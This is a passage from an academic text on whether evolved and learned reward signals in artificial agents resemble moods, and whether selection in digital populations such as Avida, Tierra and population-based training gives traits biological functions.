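Dopamine carries the learning signal itself, while the other three determine how the learner uses such signals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth about 0.001, so the agent hardly takes it into account.

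The inverse temperature, β, determines how often the agent chooses the action it currently values most. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × value). If two actions have values of 1 and 0.5, an agent with a β of 1 chooses the better one 62% of the time, and an agent with a β of 10 does so more than 99% of the time.

Later experiments support parts of the scheme, but the brain is more complicated. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reviews some of them. Serotonin neurons fire more while rats wait for food or water, and activating these neurons makes animals more willing to wait, which fits a longer time horizon. But serotonin also seems to help animals switch when the better option changes, and a 2021 model links it to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. Short bursts of noradrenaline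 may favour the best-known action, while a steadily high level may favour exploring others, so a single setting for randomness would not capture both effects.

Doya proposed treating emotion as the system that adjusts these settings. Most neuroscientists had studied emotions as emergency programs for escaping or freezing, but Doya thought their influence on learning needed just as much study. If the settings go wrong, learning can run out of control, and Doya suggested that many affective disorders arise this way. An animal with too low a discount factor, for instance, would see little point in effort that is rewarded late.

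This proposal is too broad as a definition of emotion. An engineer might steadily lower a program's learning rate so that it gives equal weight to all its past experience. The program then adjusts one of the four settings, but hardly anyone would say it has a mood. The proposal is more plausible as an account of one thing emotions do.

Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and others evolved learning settings in 2011. An inherited setting that stays the same for life is more like a temperament than a mood, which would need an evolved mechanism that changes the settings as circumstances change.

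### Is a modulatory signal like a mood?

*Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle* describes mood traditionally, as an affective state that changes slowly, lasts a long time and has no clear object. A person can be irritable all day without being irritated by anything in particular. Both moods and emotions have valence.

The signals in these experiments resemble moods to different degrees.

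| Signal | What it affects | What sets it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning switch in Niv and colleagues' bees | Learning about both colours | Landing | One step |
| Modulatory neurons in Soltoggio and colleagues' mazes | Learning in the neurons they connect to | The network's inputs and activity | As long as that activity |
| Gases in Husbands and colleagues' robots | Responses of all neurons within a certain distance | Activity of the emitting neuron, or gas around it | Builds up and fades |
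| Four numbers in Claret and colleagues' networks | Responses throughout the network | The researchers | The whole task |
| M in Miconi and colleagues' simple tasks | All changeable connections | The network's own activity | Recomputed at every step |

Evolved neuromodulation most resembles mood and arousal in its breadth, since one signal can change how a large part of a network learns or responds without carrying a specific message. Some signals also depend on how well the agent is doing. In Miconi and colleagues' networks, the signal M reacts to rewards in complex ways that change over time. The bees' switch, however, turns learning on after a landing whether the flower is full or empty. Only the prediction error, a separate quantity, differs between good and bad landings.

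Evolved modulatory signals usually have no object, which counts against calling them emotions. Fear of a predator has the predator as its object, but a signal that raises the learning rate isn't about anything. This is hardly an objection to comparing the signals to moods, since moods don't need an object either.

These signals are less like moods in how long they last. Most of those that control learning last only as long as the activity that produces them, so they are closer to a moment of surprise. The virtual gases linger, but the networks that use them don't learn. None of these experiments has a signal that changes slowly, controls learning and depends on recent success, although nothing prevents an agent from having one that does all three.

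The sign of m can't determine whether the signal has positive or negative valence in the emotional sense, even though one sign strengthens connections and the other weakens them. Reversing the signs of η and of every connection leaving a modulatory neuron in a network from the maze experiment changes the sign of every m and every δ. Their product stays the same, so the network learns and behaves exactly as before. One of the networks that evolved to solve the double maze had a strongly negative η.

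Such networks could still have valence. A researcher might find it in what triggers the signal, or in whether the agent then approaches or avoids something. Finding it would require analyzing the whole network, and Soltoggio and colleagues left the relation between rewards and modulatory activity to future work.

The signals also lack a link to bodily needs. Niv and colleagues' bees collect nectar but never get hungry, and the maze agents have no energy to run out of. Their modulatory signals can reflect success at a task, but not whether the agent is tired, starving or safe. In *A bottom-up approach to emulating emotions using neuromodulation in agents*, Parussel (2006) recommends building the mechanisms thought to underlie emotion and keeping an open mind about what emotion is. This is a reasonable start, but an agent without needs leaves out much of what moods may do for animals. A better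 test would let modulatory neurons evolve in agents that can starve, such as Kanagawa and Doya's prey, and check whether the signals come to depend on energy and danger as well as reward.

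## Does selection inside a computer create functions?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a punishment for seeing predators appears to have spread among the prey because of what it did for their ancestors. On a selected-effects account, that would give it a function, and with it the kind of history that Tooby and Cosmides require of an emotion. But everything happened inside a computer, where no animal hunted, fled or gave birth. The case for counting the history anyway has three premises:

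1. If selection favoured a trait in a lineage because of one of its effects, then producing that effect is a function of the trait in later members of the lineage.
2. Selection requires only variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.
3. Some populations inside computers have all three.

If these claims are true, some traits in those populations have functions. Swampman is not a counterexample to this argument, because people use him to show that a history of selection is unnecessary for functions, and the argument assumes only that such a history is sufficient.

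### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. A population evolves as long as these principles hold.

Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature" with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Inheritance may work through genes, other parts of the cell or culture, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common. One of Lewontin's examples involves only molecules in a test tube. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied RNA with raw materials and an enzyme that copied it.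 When they added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity, while a mutant took 2.0 minutes and so became more common.

Philosophers have since found flaws in the details. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting anyone's success.

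Timing causes another problem, because some well-known summaries define fitness as a number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has exactly two offspring, yet A takes over. The daily growth factor λ of each type comes from the equation

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the probability of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, there will be 1,024 of A after ten days and only 32 of B. The correction matters for digital populations, where successful programs often win by copying themselves sooner.

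Earnshaw-Whyte (2012), in *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness*, goes further and argues that selection does not require heredity. None of these revisions makes it harder for a digital population to qualify.

### Programs that copy themselves

The clearest example of such a population is in Avida, a software platform that Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami began developing in 1993. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how complex traits arise.

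An organism in Avida is a computer program, a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Some of its instructions copy the loop, one instruction at a time. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each complete copy had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The organisms lived on a grid with room for 3,600. Each offspring went into its parent's cell or a neighboring one, replacing any organism already there.

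The organisms compete for energy, which in Avida means processing time. An organism gets more of it by performing logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations. The easiest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU writes a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic, and an organism has to use it at least five times to compute EQU. An organism gets no reward for an operation if any digit of the result is wrong.

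An organism's expected rate of reproduction is

fitness = replication efficiency × computational merit

Efficiency is the length of the program divided by the energy it uses in a life cycle, and merit is the product of the rewards it earns. Suppose an organism with no logical abilities has a descendant that performs two logical operations, with rewards of 2 and 4. The descendant's merit is 8, so it reproduces four times as fast as its ancestor even if the new instructions halve its efficiency. But an organism that can no longer copy itself has no offspring, whatever logical operations it performs.

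Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations for about 16,000 generations each, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. They traced one successful lineage in full. It went through 344 generations in which a child differed from its parent, and EQU appeared in the 111th. The organism that first performed EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the ability. The mutation just before had disabled one of the simplest operations and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU depended on that mutation. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although these populations tried more genotypes than the first 50.

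A trait can spread without having a function, because selection may carry it along with something useful. Biologists often struggle to rule this out, but Lenski and colleagues could test for it. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, since most of these mutations damaged other abilities. The reward for EQU therefore explains why these mutations spread. Selection also kept removing organisms that later lost EQU.

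If selection can give anything in a computer a function, the instructions for EQU have the function of computing EQU. They can malfunction, for example in a mutant that inherits them but gets one digit in 32 wrong. The evidence for this function is better than the evidence for the function of any human emotion, because the researchers have the whole history, with "no missing links" (Lenski, quoted in O'Neill 2003, *Digital Evolution*).

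### Simulating evolution or undergoing it

Simulated evolution might not give anything a function, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, describes a weather simulation as different in kind from the weather, though while making a different point. Some biologists see digital evolution in a similar way. Tom Ray, whose system Tierra inspired Avida, told O'Neill that an eminent colleague had dismissed the research by saying "It's just not biology."

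The comparison with storms assumes that selection depends on the material it operates on. A storm is moving air and water, which a weather model only represents. Selection is a pattern in how things get copied, and computers actually copy things. When an Avida organism reproduces, one physical pattern in the computer's memory causes a similar pattern to appear elsewhere, and the patterns that do this fastest become more numerous. Chess is a better comparison than weather because a real game of it can be played on a computer.

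Some programs about evolution fail this test. A spreadsheet can calculate how common a gene should become under selection without containing a population that undergoes selection.

Robert Pennock, a philosopher who worked on the Avida study, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another. Which properties are relevant depends on the purpose, so the border between a simulation and an instance can shift. On this view, Avida simulates *organic* evolution but is also an instance of evolution itself. Its lack of cells matters to a researcher who uses it to learn about bacteria, but not to one who asks why EQU spread in Avida.

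Pennock's distinction also applies within a single simulation. Kanagawa and Doya's program really copies reward weights from parent to child, with random changes, and copies some weights more often than others. The meals and hunts are only simulated, but the selection is real, because Lewontin's principles apply regardless of why some individuals reproduce more than others.

### Whose functions are they?

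Another objection is that selection does happen in these systems, but the experimenters are responsible for the results. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, points out that the experimenters engineered Avida's drive toward complexity by rewarding nine increasingly difficult operations. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs all nine has a merit of about 33.5 million, compared with 1 for the ancestor. The biologist Francisco Ayala told O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in".

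Ray had tried to avoid this in Tierra, where programs gain only by copying themselves more successfully. He argued that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms under it cannot invent their own ways to succeed. An algorithm with an explicit fitness score gives the experimenter even more control than Avida does. An evolved trait might then have a function only as a watch does, because someone wanted it for a purpose.

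But selection by people is still selection. Godfrey-Smith does not think the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters theoretically within biology, and notes that preference and choice play a causal role in many cases of "natural" selection. Garson similarly argues that when minds take part in selection, such as when animals choose mates or people choose between artefacts, the resulting functions still depend on past selection and not on anyone's present wishes.

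The designer's purpose and the selected-effects function can also differ. Suppose an experimenter wants simulated creatures to walk and scores them on how far they get in two seconds. The creatures evolve to be very tall and fall over. Their height has the selected-effects function of carrying them forward when they fall. A trait that spreads by exploiting a software bug also has a function that nobody intended. Adami told O'Neill that evolution in early versions of Avida sometimes went in a strange direction because of a bug.

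In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen separates the two kinds of function with an imaginary biologist, Alice, who builds living cells from scratch. After a blow to the head, she believes that the parts that process nutrients store information, and vice versa, but she can still assemble a working cell. Nguyen argues that the cell's nutrient-processing part has the biological function of processing nutrients, even though Alice meant it to store information. Nguyen uses the case against selected-effects theory, since no selection produced the cell. A defender of the theory would have to reject Nguyen's conclusion but could still accept that the maker's intention does not determine the biological function.

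Ayala's complaint is partly right about Avida. The researchers chose the rewards, and EQU never evolved when it was the only operation they rewarded. However, no particular simpler operation had to be rewarded. In 36 environments where one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% when every operation earned a reward. The researchers also did not supply the solutions. Their own shortest program for EQU had 19 instructions, while the evolved organisms typically relied on 28, in arrangements that varied between populations.

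The experimenters determined which abilities would be useful, much as a climate determines whether thick fur is useful. Because they did so deliberately, EQU also has a purpose in the designer's sense, but it still has the function that comes from selection.

### Does a function need something at stake?

An animal dies and decays when its heart stops, but an Avida organism that stops running remains intact in memory until a neighbour's offspring replaces it. The critic Stephen Talbott, in *Digital Evolution?* (2008), recalls his earlier essay on the "strange, disembodied life" of digital organisms.

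Taylor writes that organisms in Tierra and Avida create their copies "out of thin air", without collecting the parts from their surroundings. They also do no work to maintain their own structure, and the system automatically gives each newborn the virtual processor that runs it. In some other virtual worlds, agents have to gather resources before they can reproduce, but Taylor considers this arbitrary because the agents are not made of what they gather. Kanagawa and Doya's prey also seem not to be made of what they eat, since their food only increases a number.

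This lack matters on the theory that García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) defend in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. Their theory has clear implications for digital organisms, though they do not discuss them. They argue that natural selection does no physical work and only filters, like a sieve. Organisms do the work by keeping themselves alive and producing more offspring than will survive, and they must do this before there is anything to select. Selection therefore presupposes traits that already do something useful, so they deny that selection can make those traits functional.

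They also see a regress. If the pumping of past hearts was functional only because of still earlier selection, each explanation depends on an earlier one, and none explains what a heart contributes to an animal.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead define a part's function by what it does in the present. Organisms constantly tend to break down as entropy, or disorder, increases, and a part's function is the work it does against this tendency. They compare function to the speed of a projectile, which is distance divided by time but has a definite value at every instant. Similarly, a part's work has a direction and a size at every moment. In a mammal, for example, one could measure the work of keeping warm against the rate at which heat escapes from the skin.

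By this standard, none of the digital agents described so far has functions. The computer uses electricity to preserve the agents' patterns, but the agents do not obtain the electricity or repair the memory.

This is a serious challenge to digital functions, but it applies to selected-effects theory as a whole. Anyone who accepts it must also deny that hearts have functions because of their history. Someone who defines emotion by a history of selection therefore cannot use it to exclude only computers.

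Defenders of selected-effects theory can also answer the regress. The earliest organ that moved blood was useful but did not yet have a function. Its descendants acquired the function once selection had favoured them for moving blood, so the explanation ends with an effect rather than another function. This makes the benefit more basic than the selection, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon would say, but the theory was meant to explain why a trait exists and how it can malfunction, not how an organism stays alive.

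The same difficulty arises outside computers, with Spiegelman's RNA. The molecules did not maintain themselves, and the experimenters provided the enzyme that copied them. If the mutant's resistance to interference has a function, it is hard to see why the instructions for EQU would not have one too.

Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, presents a more extreme case, which Nguyen endorses. A population of crystals evolves by natural selection in a world without life. Bedau thinks that nothing in this world has a function. If he is right, selection is not enough to create functions, and the argument's opening premise is false. A defender could add the condition that only parts of living things have functions, but whether parts of Avida organisms have them would then depend on whether the organisms are alive. According to The New Atlantis, Pennock finds it increasingly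 difficult to doubt that they are, but many people would doubt it. The crystals may also be a poor example of selection without life, since Nguyen notes that Bedau later defended a view of life on which they count as alive.

The other option is to accept that the crystals have functions. In selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an effect that helps explain why the trait exists, and that effect need not be good for the crystal. Saying that crystals have functions sounds odd mainly because the word "function" suggests such a benefit. Having something at stake may therefore be a more reasonable condition on emotion than on function. Plausibly, nothing can be afraid unless things can go badly for it, and having a selected-effects function does not guarantee that they can.

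Van Hateren takes a position between these views. He proposes that functions require both selection and an internal process that estimates the organism's own fitness. The organism varies its behaviour more when the estimate is low, because its present behaviour is probably not working, and less when the estimate is high. Van Hateren has no direct evidence that organisms contain such a process, but in his computer models, populations with it outcompeted those without it. A digital agent could presumably have one, but in the 2003 Avida experiments no such process affected the chance of mutation per copied instruction, which was the same for every organism.

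Taylor suggests designing virtual organisms that are made entirely of the same elements as their surroundings and obey the same laws. Disturbances could damage them, so they would have to maintain themselves. Having a structure to lose would answer part of the objection, but it would not satisfy García-Valdecasas and Deacon, because simulated decay does not physically increase an organism's entropy. The comparison with storms is stronger here than it was for selection, because the right pattern can be enough for copying but not for work against physical decay.

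### What digital functions are about

Even if the prey's aversion has a function, the "predators" are only numbers, so the function might concern states of a program rather than danger. This matters because fear is normally fear of something. Garson notes that many philosophers think what a brain state represents depends on its function. If they are right, being unsure of the aversion's function leaves us unsure what the aversion is about.

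In Kanagawa and Doya's program, a predator is a set of stored values. A catch happens when the program calculates that a predator's mouth is touching a prey animal. The program then removes the prey from the population. The aversion could have spread because it helped prey avoid predators, kept certain simulated discs apart, or delayed removal. These explanations describe the same events at different levels.

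Real animals raise a similar problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's brain represents a fly, food or just something small, dark and moving. The simulation has the additional problem that the word "predator" could be an empty label, as McDermott warned. If the programmers had called the predators "erasers", the prey would have evolved in the same way.

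Whatever they are called, these objects end the lives of prey and prevent them from having more offspring. They are dangerous in the sense that matters to selection, although the danger does not include pain or injury. The aversion can therefore have the function of keeping prey away from things that would remove them from the population, but not from real carnivores, because their ancestors never met any.

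Tierra is an example that depends less on labels. Taylor describes how short programs evolved that could reproduce only by using the copying instructions of longer ones. Ray had not written these parasites into the system. They really used other programs' instructions to get copied, so they were not representations of parasites in some other world. Some of the longer programs then evolved resistance. If selection favoured the resistance because it stopped parasites from using these programs' instructions, its function concerns a real relation between programs.

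Kanagawa and Doya, by contrast, wrote the rule that lets predators eat prey and gave the prey a separate sensor reading for predators. Taylor explains that designers of virtual worlds usually fix the boundary between an organism and its environment, including what information can cross it, so the organisms cannot evolve new kinds of senses. Selection made the sight of a predator punishing for the prey, but the punishment is tied to predators in particular, and not to anything large that approaches quickly, because of how Kanagawa and Doya designed the simulation.

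Traits that evolve under an explicit fitness score can have different functions, even though the algorithm copies each agent because its score is high. Hearts and eyes both raise fitness, but they have different functions, because a heart's function is the particular thing that hearts did to raise it. Similarly, if a score counts the prey that an agent catches, a reward for novelty can have the function of making the agent search new places. Searching is useful in this case because of a formula that somebody wrote.

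### Four procedures compared

The arguments so far favour attributing selected-effects functions to evolved digital traits, if one accepts selected-effects theory. But not every way of finding a good reward function counts as evolution. Singh, Lewis and Barto found the thirst penalty by testing thousands of different candidates, none of which descended from another.

Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case in which disease kills more individuals of one type than of another and none reproduce. He largely agrees that such culling can be part of evolution by natural selection but is not enough by itself. On the traditional theory, an exhaustive search therefore creates no selected-effects functions. Roloff (2023) defends the view that only reproduced things can have such functions in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*

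Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, rejects this requirement but insists on a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Candidates in a search affect one another only when the experimenters compare scores and a better one displaces the rest. It is debatable whether this is enough. The thirst penalty certainly has a purpose in the designer's sense, because the experimenters were looking for rewards that would keep agents fed.

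In birth-and-death populations such as Kanagawa and Doya's, the simulation copies agents when its rules produce a birth, whereas Avida's organisms contain instructions for copying themselves. This makes the agents more dependent on their designers, but it does not rule out natural selection, since Lewontin's principles specify no mechanism of inheritance and Spiegelman's RNA also relied on outside help.

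The table sorts the procedures on the assumption that selected-effects theory is correct and that a system can have functions without being alive or having a body to maintain.

| Procedure | Example | Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction | Selected-effects functions | What makes an effect useful | Designer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating programs | Instructions for EQU in Avida; resistance to parasites in Tierra | All three, and the organisms do most of the copying | Yes | Faster or more reliable copying, which in Avida includes earning rewards | Yes for EQU, no for resistance |
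| Birth-and-death populations | Aversion to predators in Kanagawa and Doya's prey | All three, but the simulation does the copying | Yes, where selection and not drift spread the trait | Survival and reproduction under the rules of the simulated world | In the rules and senses, but not in the sign of the reward |
| Genetic algorithms with a score | Reward formulas in Sequeira and colleagues' foragers | All three, but the algorithm ranks and copies | Yes, as in selective breeding | A higher score | Yes, though it may differ from the selected-effects function |
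| Exhaustive search | Thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' agents | Variation only | No on the traditional theory, debatable on Garson's | A higher score | Yes |

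## Learned rewards and update rules: two timescales without evolution

Selection and exhaustive search both try many reward functions and compare how well the agents do. Gradient descent works with a single reward function and calculates how a small change in it would have altered what an agent learned, and how that would have altered the agent's success. It then changes the reward function in the direction that helps, which researchers call a *meta-gradient*. The method still has an inner and an outer loop, but the outer loop doesn't use reproduction or selection.

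### Differentiating through learning

The method involves two sets of adjustable numbers. One set, θ, determines the agent's policy π, and the other, η, determines its reward function. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, use two updates, which look like this for a single action. The inner loop changes the policy:

θ′ = θ + α G(η) ∇θ log π(a | s, θ)

Here a is the action the agent took in state s, α is a step size, and G(η) is the discounted sum of the learned rewards that followed. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. An action that leads to high reward therefore becomes more common.

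The outer loop changes the reward function:

η′ = η + β G(life) ∇θ′ log π(a | s, θ′) ∇η θ′

G(life) is what the designer wants, such as the food collected over the rest of the agent's life, and β is another step size. The final factor, ∇η θ′, measures how much the new policy would change if the reward function changed slightly. A computer can calculate this because the inner update is a formula that contains η.

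Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and turns left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). It starts with θ at 0, so the probability is one half. Turning left earns a reward of η, which also starts at 0, and turning right earns nothing. Both step sizes are 1. The agent turns left. For this policy, ∇θ log π is 1 minus the probability of turning left, or 0.5, so

θ′ = 0 + η × 0.5

Since η is 0, the agent learns nothing, but each unit of η would have raised θ by 0.5. The agent then happens to turn left again and finds food worth 1. The outer update is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, so η rises to 0.25. The next newborn will find turning left slightly rewarding, and one left turn will raise its probability of turning left to 0.531. If the second left turn had given a reward of −1 instead, η would have fallen to −0.25, and the next newborn would find turning left punishing.

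In a real agent, a reward can affect thousands of later updates, which is too many to trace. Zheng and colleagues therefore trace only a limited number and train a separate network to estimate how well the agent will do over the rest of its life.

### Rewards that gradient descent has learned

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, had applied a simpler version to agents playing Atari games. The policy learned from the game score plus a small learned reward, while the learned reward changed only in ways that should increase the score. Both changed within a single agent's lifetime, and no agent passed anything on to another.

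Agents with a learned reward did better than ordinary ones on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. But the researchers tried several settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best result, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tuning.

The researchers did no such tuning for each task when they trained simulated bodies to move. They made the training harder by withholding the task's reward and delivering it every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of the five bodies and hindered the fifth, a four-legged "ant". When the researchers trained policies on the learned reward alone, three bodies did about as well as with both rewards, one did better and one did worse. The learned reward evidently contained enough information about the task to train a policy on its own.

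The 2019 experiments are closer to evolution because they span many lifetimes, each made up of many episodes, or attempts at the task. Each agent starts untrained, like Kanagawa and Doya's prey, and only the reward function carries over. The reward function is a neural network with a memory of everything the agent has done and received, so it can reward the same action differently early and late in life. Zheng and colleagues tested it in four small grid worlds.

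| World | What the agent cannot know at birth | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rooms | Where an invisible goal is | Visiting new places until it finds the goal, then going straight there |
| Three objects | Their values: A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, C between 0 and 0.5 | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one; avoiding B throughout |
| Key and boxes | The values of three boxes, which have the same ranges | Collecting the key first, which opens any box |
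| Changing objects | Which of A and C is good, since they swap values every 250 episodes | Giving up the current favourite shortly before the swap |

The behaviour in the empty rooms resembles curiosity. Standard novelty bonuses also made agents explore, but they kept encouraging exploration after the agents had found the goal, which hindered them. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because each lifetime had only one goal.

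This is better evidence than the foraging-bird experiment that curiosity can arise because it is useful. The bird's reward formula contained a novelty term from the start, while the network in the empty rooms had no such term. The researchers did choose to give the network access to the agent's history, and performance fell sharply when they removed it.

The avoidance of object B is like an inherited aversion. B was never worth having in any lifetime, so a newborn agent had nothing to gain by trying it, and the learned reward punished every approach. In the last world, the reward for the current favourite became negative a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt. The swaps came at the same times in every lifetime, so the network could have learned when to expect them, though a person might call this behaviour boredom.

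Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned rewards to new kinds of agent. The rewards still worked when left and right were reversed, when agents could also move diagonally, and when they learned by Q-learning instead of the method used in training. Policies that an outer loop had trained directly did badly when the directions were reversed. They had been quicker in the original setting because an agent that inherits a policy does not have to learn to walk around first. An agent that inherits a reward function learns more slowly, but the reward function can still work after changes in the body that would make an inherited skill useless.

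### Discovering the update rule itself

An outer loop can also shape how an agent learns. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-written inner update with a neural network. In each state, the agent outputs a policy and 30 other numbers with no preassigned meaning. The network takes in these numbers, the rewards and the probabilities of the actions taken, and computes how to adjust both the policy and the 30 numbers. Gradient descent then improves the network according to how well agents do after learning with it.

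The researchers used 15 simple training environments, most of them grid worlds. The outer loop produced something like a value function without anyone designing one, because the 30 numbers came to contain information about future rewards. From these numbers alone, a small additional network could estimate the true value of states in new grid worlds almost as accurately as a standard method. It could also estimate values for shorter time horizons, which the standard method's single number could not provide.

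The same update rule then trained agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than the environments it was trained in. The agents did better than humans on 14 games. Overall, the rule did worse than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, but it beat A2C on a few games and in most of the training environments.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version in *DiscoRL*, published in *Nature*. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and all used the same update network. The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unfamiliar tasks. They then added those collections to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks,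 and they improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

Again, nobody had specified what the agents' predictions would mean. Some came to signal upcoming large rewards, and others how random the agent's future choices would be. The rewards in both projects came from the environments, so the outer loop determined how agents learned from good and bad outcomes but not which outcomes were good. This weakens any comparison of the predictions with hope and uncertainty, and it makes the discovered rules more like evolved neuromodulation than like the prey's inherited aversion.

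### A borderline case: agents that copy the winners

Some systems combine gradient descent with selection. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

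A win or loss comes only after thousands of actions, and agents that learned from this result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of 13 numbers, which set how rewarding it found events such as capturing a flag. The agent learned its policy from these internal rewards. Meanwhile, population-based training changed the tables as follows:

1. The program regularly compared an agent with another member of the population, using their records to estimate which would win.
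2. If one was sufficiently weaker, it copied the other's policy, reward table and learning settings.
3. Each copied reward had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down.
4. The agent then played 1,000 games before its rewards could change again.

The trained agents won more often than strong human players. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won 25% of their games against a pair of agents. Agents that learned from the game's standard points played worse than strong humans. But they had also trained against themselves rather than in a population, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the internal rewards.

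This population meets Lewontin's conditions because the tables vary, agents copy them with small random changes, and some tables leave more copies than others. The population has only 30 places, so each new copy replaces something else. If selection inside a computer can create functions, these internal rewards can have functions even on the traditional theory.

It is harder to tell which reward tables are useful, because an agent copies its policy and reward table together. A table can spread because it comes with a skilful policy, even if the agent learned that policy under an earlier table. The 1,000 games between changes give a new table time to influence play, but they do not remove this problem. Kanagawa and Doya avoided it by having newborns inherit no policy. One could test whether the evolved tables were themselves useful by giving them to untrained agents, as Zheng and colleagues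 did with their learned rewards.

### Functions without reproduction

When gradient descent alone shapes a reward function, nothing reproduces. If Garson's generalised theory is right, the reward function can still have a selected-effects function, because something can acquire one by outlasting others in a population due to some effect it has.

One of Garson's main examples is the developing brain. Young brains form many synapses (connections between neurons) and then lose those that are not active often enough, as Bourrat (2021) explains in *Function, persistence, and selection*. Synapses do not reproduce, but some survive because of what they do. Garson counts this as selection and regards the requirement of reproduction as arbitrary, because the generalised theory explains a trait's existence and its malfunctions just as the traditional one does.

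Garson first required only that members of a population affect one another's survival, to exclude the rocks on the beach. Critics replied that stones in a rock tumbler also meet this requirement, since they wear one another down. Garson now requires that the members affect one another through their use of common resources, as two mice do when they race for the same food pellet. This requirement excludes the stones in the tumbler.

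Bourrat thinks any such restriction is arbitrary. Two plants at the edge of a desert may differ in how well they survive drought, and selection can favour one even if neither affects the other. The simplest mathematical models of selection also leave out interactions. Bourrat therefore accepts that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, but considers that function weak and uninteresting. On this view, functions vary in strength, and strong ones usually require multiplication. When a useful variant multiplies, the next improvement is likely to arise in something that already has the first, so complex traits such as eyes can build up, which cannot happen among rocks that only persist.

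In reply, Garson argues that a population without interactions has no natural boundary. An investigator could define the population as the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America, but functions are not supposed to depend on such a choice. This is a reasonable concern, but it does not show that the desert plants are not under selection. Bourrat seems right about what selection requires. Garson's restriction is easier to defend as an account of when biologists would call a result of selection a function.

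### What competes inside one network?

Both theories require a set of entities, some of which last longer or multiply more than others. When gradient descent changes a single network, it is not obvious what those entities would be.

They might be successive versions of the network, but each version replaces the last without competing against an alternative. In the earlier example, the reward for turning left went from 0 to 0.25 without any agent with a different reward having to live and fail.

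A formula that Bourrat suggests for measuring degrees of function makes the point more precise. The *Price equation* divides the change in the average value of a trait, z, into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is how many successors an item leaves, counting itself if it persists, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the successors differ from the original. The first part is selection, the change that occurs because items with certain traits leave more successors. The second is change within items or between parents and offspring.

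Suppose two of Jaderberg's agents have rewards of 1.0 and 1.2 for capturing a flag, and the second replaces the first. The average rises from 1.1 to 1.2, and the selection part accounts for the whole increase. If gradient descent instead raises a single agent's reward from 1.1 to 1.2, the selection part is zero, because with only one item there are no differences between items for w to vary with. The selection part is also zero for DiscoRL, because its hundreds of agents all share one update network.

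If the selection part measures function, a network changed only by gradient descent has less function than a rock on a beach. This is odd, because gradient descent builds each step on the previous one and can produce extremely complex outcomes, which Bourrat says persistence alone cannot do. Bourrat's contrast between persisting and multiplying leaves out a process that repeatedly improves one thing.

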